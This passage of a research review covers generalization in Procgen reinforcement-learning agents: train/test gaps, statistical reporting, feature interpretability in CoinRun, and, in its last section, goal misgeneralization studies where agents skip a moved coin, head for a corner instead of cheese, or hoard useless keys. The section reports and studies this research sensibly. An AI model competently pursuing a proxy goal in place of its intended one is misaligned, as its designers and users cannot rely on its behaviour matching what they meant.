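Keshari's agents were weak, with an average normalized score of only 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps. The recommended training length under the easy protocol is 25 million steps, and Keshari's code also omitted the reward scaling used in standard implementations. Better-trained policies tend to favor particular actions more strongly, so the two action rules might differ less. The Heist result seems less dependent on weak training, since by Keshari's reading the held-out curve in the original Procgen paper ends near 2, also close to chance. The study covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, with only three runs per encoder in most of them. Keshari also chose the statistical tests after seeing a first analysis, and reports that the choice affected how many greedy policies counted as low-scoring. Three are at or below the floor under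 a looser test, and two are significantly below it under the chosen test.

The runs of 8 and 25 million steps also differed in batch size. PPO collects experience from several copies of the game at once before each update, and Keshari used 16 copies for the short runs and 256 for the long ones. The short runs made 1,953 updates of 4,096 steps each, and the long runs made 381 updates of 65,536 steps each. From the short runs to the long ones, StarPilot's gap went from −0.23 to 2.11, and Heist's training return rose from 4.42 to 6.94. Either longer training or larger batches could explain both changes.

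Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that PPO often stalls because each update moves the policy too far based on too little experience, so the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. They tested this on 512 procedurally generated robot bodies that had to move to a target. When training had stalled, the agents resumed learning at once after the researchers strengthened the pull towards older versions of the policy, which makes each update smaller. Running more parallel copies of the environment also makes each update smaller, and bases it on more data. In Kinetix, a physics environment with procedurally generated tasks, agents trained on the usual 2,048 copies stopped improving within ten billion steps, while agents trained on about a million copies kept improving up to a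 trillion.

Beukman and colleagues did not test Procgen, and they analysed only tasks with frequent rewards, whereas Heist gives a reward only at the end of a level. We don't know how much of the change in Keshari's agents comes from this effect. However large it is, the agents still performed at chance on new Heist levels in both set-ups.

### The encoder and the mix of levels

A gap depends on the network as well as on the levels. The averaging step that Trumpp and colleagues added to IMPALA-CNN shrank the gap on the easy setting, with the same levels and algorithm. To find out why, they took BigFish screens and shifted all the fish together by up to eight pixels over a fixed background. The fish kept their positions relative to each other, so the best action should normally stay the same. The shift changed the action probabilities of the standard IMPALA-CNN agent substantially, and those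 of the agent with averaging much less. On the hard setting, averaging raised the training scores too, so whether it shrinks or widens the gap may depend on the difficulty.

A smaller gap isn't always better. In Keshari's BigFish runs, agents with the standard encoder scored 2.10 on training levels and 1.22 on new ones, a gap of 0.88. The FPN agents scored 6.70 and 4.42, a gap more than twice as large, but they played far better on new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point, noting that some gaps are small only because the agents do poorly on both sets of levels.

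The gap also doesn't show which levels the agent fails on. A Procgen level number identifies a level without describing its contents. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that levels within the easy setting differ greatly in difficulty, and that some are harder than levels in the hard setting. If the held-out sample happens to contain more long or crowded levels than the training set, part of the gap reflects that difference rather than a failure to generalize. A random floor can reveal such an imbalance only if the imbalance changes how well random play scores. In a game where random play almost never scores, the floor is close to zero on both easy and hard levels.

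C-Procgen is a modified version of the software that lets researchers change more than 200 settings across the sixteen games, such as the number of sections in a Ninja level, the agent's speed and the size of the rewards. It can also report the settings used in each episode, so a researcher could compare training and held-out returns on levels of the same length. The extra control makes each step take about 10% longer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no standard test protocol, and that results from studies with different settings will be hard to compare.

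### Few runs and different scales

Training the same agent twice from different random starting weights can give quite different scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller groups of those runs to see what a typical paper, with only a few runs, would have reported. The median score across games became reliable only with 50 to 100 runs, while most published results on those games came from three or five.

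"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested published claims that one method beats another on Procgen, using ten runs per game for each of six algorithms. It estimated the probability that a run of the supposedly better method scores higher on a randomly chosen game. For several claims this was only 50% to 70%, where 50% means neither method is more likely to score higher. For the claim that UCB-DrAC, which selects image distortions to train with, beats PLR, which selects levels to replay, it was 40% to 50%. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method that wins narrowly on every game gets the same score as one that wins every game by a wide margin.

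Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. To compute it, they randomly resample the runs with replacement, separately for each game, recalculate the overall score, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which varies less between sets of runs than the median and is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the mean.

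Normalization adds another source of confusion. Trumpp and colleagues describe the lower constant, R_min, as the score of a random agent, but it comes from agents trained with a blank screen. In CoinRun, R_min is 5, while random play earned 3.28 in Keshari's tests, a normalized score of −0.34. Keshari's Dodgeball agents did significantly better than random play but still had a normalized score of −0.02. An agent that can't see is therefore a stricter baseline than random play. The constants also differ between difficulty settings. StarPilot's maximum is 64 on easy and 35 on hard.

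The organizers of a 2020 Procgen competition ranked entries by their average normalized return. Their report, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), argues that a few games are unlikely to dominate this average because the developers designed the games to be similarly difficult. This argument is reasonable when nearly every score lies between 0 and 1. Many papers instead divide each score by PPO's score on the same game. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games can then largely determine the average.

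### Visual difficulty and learning difficulty

Even a well-scaled average can combine different kinds of difficulty. In *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the difficulty of interpreting the screen from the difficulty of learning what to do. They trained PPO agents on 500 levels of each game for 200 million steps.

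The researchers measured a game's visual difficulty by how much the held-out results improved when they replaced the normal image with simplified ones, in which colours marked either objects against background or each type of object. To measure learning difficulty, they gave all agents the image with labelled object types but delivered each reward only with probability p, which they lowered from 1 to 0.25. They divided the size of each reward by p, so the average reward and the best strategy stayed the same while the feedback became less regular. The more the results changed as p fell, the harder they judged the game to learn.

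| | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to see** | BossFight, Chaser, FruitBot, Heist, Jumper, Miner | BigFish, Leaper |
| **Harder to see** | CaveFlyer, Climber, CoinRun, Dodgeball, Ninja, Plunder, StarPilot | Maze |

A game is "easier" here if clearer images or more regular rewards made relatively little difference, so agents may still play it badly. Heist is in the easiest group, but Keshari's agents never beat chance on its new levels.

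Eight of the sixteen games are visually harder and only three are harder to learn, so a better visual system has more chances to raise the average than a better learning rule. Govindarajan and colleagues, for example, trained a visual system without rewards to predict the next frame of a game, which taught it to pick out moving objects, and then gave its output to the agent. They tested it on the seven games with consistent motion. Held-out performance rose by 29% in StarPilot, 71% in Dodgeball and 3,365% in Climber, the three visually harder games. Among the other four games, it rose by 8% in Chaser and 38% in BigFish but fell by 40% in BossFight and 118% in Leaper, where the agent has to recognize colours that the system discards. The benefit was significant for the visually harder games and much weaker when they pooled all the games.

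A percentage change measured from a score near zero can dominate an average. The plain average of these percentages is a gain of 479%, but without Climber, where the comparison agent presumably scored close to zero, it is a loss of 2%.

### What a readable gap reports

Keshari recommends testing one finished agent on both sets of levels, using the same stated action rule and fixing the seeds that select the levels. Keshari also recommends choosing the statistical tests in advance and measuring the floor on both sets, which takes minutes. Readers also need the two returns behind the gap, the results for each game, the number of runs with an interval, the encoder, the number of parallel copies and, for normalized scores, the normalization constants.

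The Heist agents trained with PPO for 25 million steps on 200 levels at the easy setting, using 256 parallel copies of the environment. The results cover twelve runs, six with each encoder, with sampled actions and three seeded selections of levels. Training return is 6.94, against a floor of 3.54. Held-out return is 3.00, against a floor of 3.15, a difference of −0.15 (95% interval −0.73 to 0.44).

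## Do more varied levels produce features that people can interpret?

Returns measure how well an agent plays, but not what its network detects on the screen. An agent that has memorized 100 levels should have different features from one that recognizes coins and enemies, and examining those features one by one might show the difference. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the features of CoinRun agents in *Understanding RL Vision*. They could make sense of few features in agents trained on a few hundred levels, but of most features in agents trained on ten thousand or more. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do.

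A feature is interpretable in this sense if a person can tell what it responds to and why that matters in the game. Levels of abstraction range from colours and edges, to whole objects such as coins, to combinations of objects and the rules of the game. The argument for the "only if" half is that a network benefits from a general coin detector only if coins appear in many different surroundings, since otherwise it can overfit. Hilton and colleagues are less sure of the "if" half, because a network has no reason to represent something that varies but doesn't affect the reward. They still expect it to hold very often, since they think networks usually fail to generalize because of a lack of diversity.

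### From a hidden layer to a list of objects

Hilton and colleagues trained their main agent with PPO for about two billion time steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent sees one frame at a time, has no memory and fails about one level in 200. Its network is based on the IMPALA design but has five convolutional layers instead of twelve. In the deeper network, the features that identify objects were scattered over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. In the smaller network, they were concentrated in the third layer, so the whole analysis uses that layer.

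The third layer has 32 channels, each with a value at every position on a grid covering the screen. That is far too many numbers to read directly, so the first step is to find out which of them matter. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output V(x) for a screen x is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted a little for each step that takes. Write V(x) = F(A(x)), where A computes the activity of the third layer and F is the rest of the network. A method called integrated gradients then divides the critic's output among the activations:

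attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

The gradient ∇F gives the sensitivity of the output to each activation. The integral averages this sensitivity as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values, and ⊙ multiplies each average by the matching activation. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the network's value for this screen and the value it would output if all the third layer's activations were zero.

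A simpler method would multiply each activation by the gradient at its actual value, but the resulting attributions can be badly wrong. Suppose F(a) equals a up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and the activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the simpler method gives an attribution of zero, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 without this activation. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In practice, the researchers averaged over ten points along the path.

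The second step reduces the 32 channels to a handful of features. Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand screens and put them in a matrix M, with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates M as a product WH, with no negative entries in W or H. Each row of H is a feature, represented as a direction in the space of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows. Most of the directions were close to a single channel, so this step mainly picked out the channels that had the most influence on the critic.

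To name a feature, the researchers looked at the patches of game screens where it was most active. One feature responded to coins, another to buzzsaws (stationary blades that kill on contact) and a third to enemies moving left. Some labels were less certain, and one in a list of sixteen ends with a question mark. The strongest examples also may not show everything a feature responds to. All the example patches for a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contain buzzsaws, but the feature often responds to platforms without one. The coin feature also responds to a white square in the top left corner, which this version of the game displays when the character is running right at full speed.

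### Tracing mistakes and removing features

The researchers overlaid a colour for each feature on the screen, and could then usually work out why the agent had failed a level. In one case, a passing enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent, which has no memory, drifted too far to the right and hit the buzzsaw when it came back into view. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box by accident and landed on an enemy.

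They also looked for moments when the critic's estimate changed abruptly. It once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85% because the crouching character, dressed in grey-blue, resembled a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

Attributions don't always have the expected sign. The buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one at the position next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the level generator are responsible. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for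 the wall. Both methods give the same output on every CoinRun level but different attributions.

Hand-picked examples can make almost any label look good, so the researchers also tested two labels by removing the features. If v is a feature's direction, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

deletes the part of the layer's activity that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network no longer received the feature. Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

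| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths on buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures nearly unchanged. Removing the other feature caused many more deaths from enemies moving left. It also caused some deaths from enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around.

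The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness would. Repeating the edit raised this share to about half at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the short list of features doesn't include.

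This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the feature. But Hilton and colleagues edited only the agent trained on unlimited levels, so the edits support their method of finding features without showing whether more levels make features easier to interpret.

### Interpretability against the number of levels

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two networks at each of seven training set sizes and extracted eight features from each network. Two researchers rated every network's features without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the critic made sense. In the table, the completion rates are averages over the two networks, and the interpretability scores are averages over the four combinations of network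 and rater.

| Training levels | Held-out levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 | 70–96 |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the differences between them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly over the episode, as though the network had memorized how many steps remained. The network's features also responded to irrelevant background objects. Song and colleagues had found a similar reliance on scenery in *Sonic*.

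The overall trend is unlikely to be noise. All twelve ratings at 10,000 or more levels are higher than all twelve at 1,000 or fewer, although the lowest rating in the first group (53.75%) is only just above the highest in the second (52.5%). Finer comparisons are much less reliable. One rater gave 52.5% to a network trained on 100 levels, and the other gave the same network 8.75%. Without the higher rating, the average at 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, so the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels is probably noise. At 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 levels, the raters disagreed about which of the two networks was easier to interpret.

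The raters must also have given partial credit, because counting features out of eight would give multiples of 12.5%, and most of the ratings aren't. They weren't fully blind to the size of the training set, because a smooth graph of the critic's estimate suggests a small one. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which makes a clear trend more likely to appear. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge these flaws, describe the results as mainly illustrative and call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

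The second rating criterion causes a further problem, which better blinding wouldn't solve. Suppose a feature responds reliably to one cloud and raises the critic's estimate because that cloud is near the end of a memorized level. The feature would be easy to understand, but it would get a lower rating because background objects aren't supposed to matter. The ratings partly measure whether a feature is useful on new levels, and to that extent they were bound to rise with generalization.

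Even so, generalization and interpretability don't rise at the same rate. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of unseen levels, but the raters could make sense of only about a third of their features. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 levels raised completion of unseen levels by just over one percentage point and interpretability by 17 points. Either an agent can generalize well using features that people can't interpret, or the eight extracted features left out some that the agent relied on.

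### Why only the objects were readable

The seven training sets differ in how many layouts they contain but hardly differ in textures or rules, because CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns and the same few rules everywhere. Hilton and colleagues use this to explain what they found in their main agent. Its early layers contained what looked mostly like memorized combinations of colours, which are enough to tell a few fixed drawings apart. Its late layers contained mixtures of several objects that were hard to decipher. Only the third layer had features that were easy to interpret, and these identified and located objects, whose arrangement the generator randomizes.

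This fits the hypothesis well, but it compares layers of one network, where the kind of variety can't be separated from depth. Late layers might be hard to read in any agent, however much the rules of its game vary. A proper test would keep the layouts as they are and add variety at another level of abstraction, to see whether readable features appear there.

Hilton and colleagues came close to running such a test while trying to get a different technique, gradient-based feature visualization, to work. This technique starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make a chosen feature more active. With networks trained to classify photographs, it often produces recognizable textures and parts of objects. With the CoinRun network, it produced shapeless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. The researchers suspected that a lack of visual variety was the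 cause, so they retrained the agent with procedurally generated artwork for the objects. They also tried adding noise to the screen, independently for each pixel and in larger patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to mislead it. None of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

Their explanation is that CoinRun doesn't demand much visual ability, so even with varied artwork, an agent can get by on shortcuts such as small configurations of pixels. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If added variety fails to produce interpretable features, someone can always say that the task didn't require the network to handle that variety. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a way to measure the relevant diversity before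 looking at the features.

### Visual variety in other agents

An earlier experiment with simulated robots had more success. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents to move a robot arm to a red target using a camera image. For half of the agents, the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at every time step. The experiment also used two kinds of arm, each with and without sensors for the arm's position. Five networks were trained for each combination of conditions, 40 in total.

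They used the same kind of feature visualization, starting from noise. The first-layer filters were simple and colourful without the changing colours, but looked more like edge detectors and had stronger contrast with them. With the changing colours, second-layer filters also resembled the red target against a blue-green surround.

To check this impression, Dai and colleagues treated each filter as an image, split it into waves of different frequencies and computed how evenly its power was spread over them. A random filter spreads its power widely, while a filter with a regular pattern such as stripes concentrates it in a few frequencies. Randomization shifted the filters towards concentrated power. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of this measure with and without randomization was 0.25 in the first layer and 0.04 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported p-value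 for the first layer is about 10⁻²⁶, but the calculation assumes that every filter is an independent observation. Filters in the same network are trained together, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

Low-level variety therefore changed low-level features roughly as the diversity hypothesis predicts. However, the study compares only two amounts of variety, and nobody rated how well they could interpret the filters. A regular pattern isn't necessarily meaningful. Visualizations can also make a useful filter look inactive. One agent had a filter whose visualization was almost black, but switching it off lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%. The task mattered too, since the agents for the harder of the two arms developed structured filters even without randomization.

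Dai and colleagues also report that randomization made representations more "entangled". They mean that the network's activity overlapped more across test conditions, such as normal and dim lighting, so it responded in much the same way despite the visual change. The term does not imply that the representations became harder to interpret.

Variety doesn't always have this effect. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent on very dark and very light backgrounds with nothing in between. The agent's representations of the same situations fell into two separate groups, one for each range of backgrounds, while an agent trained with an additional regularization term represented both similarly. The gap between dark and light may have made it easy for the first agent to learn two separate solutions. *Network Randomization* (2019) trained CoinRun agents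 on randomly altered images and reports that their representations were more stable when the game's appearance changed. Both papers varied only the visuals and compared representations using two-dimensional maps of the network's activity. They did not test whether people could interpret single features, which can be unreadable even when a representation ignores the background.

### Later work on game agents

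No published study appears to have repeated the CoinRun experiment that varied the number of training levels. Hilton and colleagues released the weights of the networks they trained on each number of levels, so other researchers could collect new interpretability ratings, with more raters and proper blinding, without training new networks.

Another line of research, on semantic clustering, tests whether screens that mean the same thing to a player, such as two that show a gap ahead, produce similar activity in the network even when they look different. In earlier studies, researchers couldn't always tell whether a network grouped screens by meaning or just by similar pixels. They also relied on features defined by hand for each game, and on two-dimensional maps that can differ from run to run. Work in 2024 and 2025 used Procgen games, including CoinRun, Ninja and FruitBot, where the same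 situation occurs in many layouts. This helps separate meaning from appearance, but using varied levels this way doesn't test whether the variety causes the clusters. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) has the same limitation, because it compares attention and clustering across five kinds of agent trained on procedurally generated environments, not across amounts of diversity.

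A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, could make such comparisons less dependent on the choice of layer and channel. Networks may store more features than they have channels, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these apart. In the notation of *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), it approximates an activity vector x as

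x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b,

where each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than channels, but training allows only a few of them to be active at once. That paper applied the method to models trained on chess and Othello transcripts, which are language models and not reinforcement learning agents.

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to 24 agents trained to play the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features for a layer of 512 units, and at most 50 could be active at once. Between 70% and 85% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 2,500 games. In language models, dead and extremely rare features together sometimes make up 10% to 50% of the total.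 The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, but this relationship explained only about a third of the variation in scores.

Most of the features that were active neither too often nor too rarely seemed interpretable to DuPlessie, though a large minority did not. One feature was most active when the player was leaving the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up, and it made the agent less likely to move back down or to the right. Another feature combined two unrelated situations, even though the autoencoder had plenty of unused features that could have separated them.

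The corner feature challenges the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis, because a person can easily understand it even though *Ms. Pacman* has no random level generator and the feature is tied to one place in a fixed maze. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the agent still met many different situations in that maze. The enemies' movements depend on the player's earlier actions, and DuPlessie added random and repeated actions during training. The study never varied this kind of diversity. But the feature does show that being readable and being general are different properties, which the CoinRun ratings partly combined.

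In some agents, sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained them on an agent for a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. All the interpretable features they found were already present in single channels of the network, just as most of the CoinRun features had been close to single channels. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), found that many channels represent the agent's tendency to move in a particular direction, soon or later on. Such features describe a plan, which is more abstract than an object. Sokoban's rules are as fixed as CoinRun's, so features more abstract than objects can evidently be interpretable even when the rules are fixed. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that plans vary because layouts do, but the hypothesis would then need a clearer account of which kind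 of variety counts at which level of abstraction. Neither paper reports comparing agents trained on different numbers of puzzles.

Single channels or directions aren't always enough, though. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to show that one model represented each connection between two maze cells with two features. One was specific to that connection, and the other was a generic feature tied to the semicolon that follows each connection in the maze's written description. Editing along a single direction found by a probe would disturb both features, which helps explain why some earlier attempts at such edits failed.

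Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts objects of different shapes into four buckets and has to work out the rule only from whether the game accepts each move. Each episode uses one of two rules, and each shape belongs in a different bucket under each rule. The agent typically tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move. Some features matched this strategy closely. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that is right under only one of the rules and succeeded about half the time.

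The summary scores need careful interpretation. Whenever the agent chose a given bucket, at least one of the features that were right about that bucket at least 80% of the time was active. But when any feature in that group was active, the agent was choosing the bucket only 51% of the time, because different features were wrongly active on different occasions. The researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, which favours features related to the chosen shape and bucket. The experiment can't show whether more variety would make the features clearer, because it used the same two rules throughout. Training agents on two, twenty and two hundred rules would test whether the diversity hypothesis holds for a game's rules, which CoinRun never varies.

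## Why do agents trained on varied levels still learn the wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues examined had a feature for coins, and coins usually raised its critic's estimate, but this doesn't show that the agent was heading for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained similar agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

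### Losing a skill and keeping the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The proxy earned high reward in training because the two goals coincided there. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, called it "objective robustness failure".

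An agent that does badly in a new setting has usually lost its skills. In a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of a CoinRun agent that sees the screen with altered contrast. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped an agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down, and the agent got stuck near one edge of the map. An agent that has lost its skills tends to score around zero, but one that keeps them can score much lower. When Shah and colleagues paired the same agent with a partner that visited targets in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly.

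Koch and colleagues list three conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, because an agent that has only memorized action sequences can't competently pursue any goal there. Second, a proxy goal must roughly track the reward during training. Third, the proxy must stop tracking the reward in the test. Varied levels therefore help make this failure possible.

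Training on varied levels doesn't prevent an agent from learning a proxy goal if no level separates that goal from the intended one. Suppose one agent is rewarded for touching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level, and both start with the same weights and use the same random numbers. If the two rewards arrive at the same time step in every training level, PPO makes exactly the same updates to both agents. They end up as the same network, whether they train on 500 levels or 100,000. Only a level where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal could make a difference, and CoinRun's generator never produces such a level.

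Agents can learn the wrong goal, meaning one the designer did not intend, because the training rewards fit several goals. An agent that does so may have learned everything its rewards could teach it, so it may seem unfair to fault it for missing a distinction that its training never contained. Koch and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the missing distinction is the problem they want to demonstrate. Realistic tasks probably have reliable proxies for the intended goal too.

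### CoinRun with the coin moved

The CoinRun agents had an IMPALA-style encoder and no memory, and trained with PPO on ordinary hard levels for 200 million steps. They were then tested on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, and videos on their *Goal Misgeneralization* website show an agent that avoids monsters and obstacles, goes to the end of the level and gets no reward before time runs out.

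The share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent pursues them, because many coins are in its path anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a baseline for hitting an invisible coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline for *CoinRun*. Their baseline policy randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. Across 50,000 test levels, this policy got the coin 55.50% of the time, and a trained agent got it 59.13% of the time. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better because it avoided monsters and lava and didn't get stuck. In one level, that agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

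Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could learn to achieve the goal with little extra training. Otherwise, they would count the failure as a loss of capability. This is a real possibility in CoinRun, because an agent that has always found the coin at the far right has never needed to learn to turn back.

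Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, although they were testing a remedy. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used images from 50 test levels, without rewards, to form two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. A person then chose the hypothesis that matched the coin. After another 100,000 steps of training on that goal, 0.05% of the original 200 million, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so it apparently had most of the necessary skills already. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the comparison isn't exact because it also received the previous frame and action as input.

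Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. They counted how often each agent missed the coin but reached the end, and how often it died or got stuck before the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels cut the first kind of failure to roughly a third, but the second kind became more frequent. An agent that dies or gets stuck early can't run past the coin, so this increase could explain part of the drop. Still, most of the drop more likely happened because the agents got better at pursuing the coin.

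### Cheese in the corner and surplus keys

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese at a random spot in a maze. Langosco and colleagues reversed the CoinRun procedure by modifying the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, then testing the agents on the ordinary game. The walls differed in every maze, so the agents had learned to find their way through unfamiliar mazes, but they used that skill to go to the corner and ignored the cheese.

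The researchers also trained a series of agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions ignored the cheese less often in the test. But enlarging the region changes two things at once. The cheese is away from the corner in more of the training mazes, and it is typically farther away, so those mazes distinguish the two goals more strongly.

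In both games, the proxy always coincides with the reward during training. Keys and Chests, a modified version of Procgen's Heist, is different because the proxy is a step towards the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze and gets a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In a training level with three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests, so each key it finds lets it collect one more reward. In a test level with six keys and three chests, the last three keys have no use. Koch and colleagues found that the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. These detours lower its return under the training objective, which discounts rewards by 0.1% per step, so a chest opened 100 steps later counts for about 10% less.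 Sometimes the agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there.

The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Many of the same runs would also fit the goal of collecting all the keys first and then opening the chests. But an agent with that goal would eventually open every chest, only later than necessary, so the runs that end at the inventory fit the researchers' description better. The much lower return on the test levels isn't enough to show which description is right, because the number of chests an agent can open may differ between training and test levels.

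### The actor and the critic

So far, "the agent's goal" has meant whatever the actor's behaviour seems to aim at. But the critic also learns what is valuable, and its estimates may not match that goal. These estimates guide the updates during training, but they don't affect play in a test, where only the actor chooses actions.

Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images and found that its value estimate was the same whether or not the coin was present. The critic assigned high value to being at the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable so that the character could run through it. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases it ran straight through, leaving the place to which the critic assigned high value.

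A small calculation shows how far apart the two are. PPO judges an action by its advantage, which for a single step is

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V(s) the critic's estimate before the step and V(s′) its estimate afterwards. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 at the wall and 0.5 beyond it. Running through the wall brings no reward, so with γ close to 1 the advantage is about −0.4. By the critic's standard, the actor makes a serious mistake every time.

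The critic seems to have learned something like "be at the end wall" and the actor something like "go right". I am less confident about the actor. In training, the coin was at the wall and touching it ended the episode, so the actor was never trained on what to do after arriving. It may keep running because it learned to prefer going right, or because it never learned to stop.

### Does the critic value the coin?

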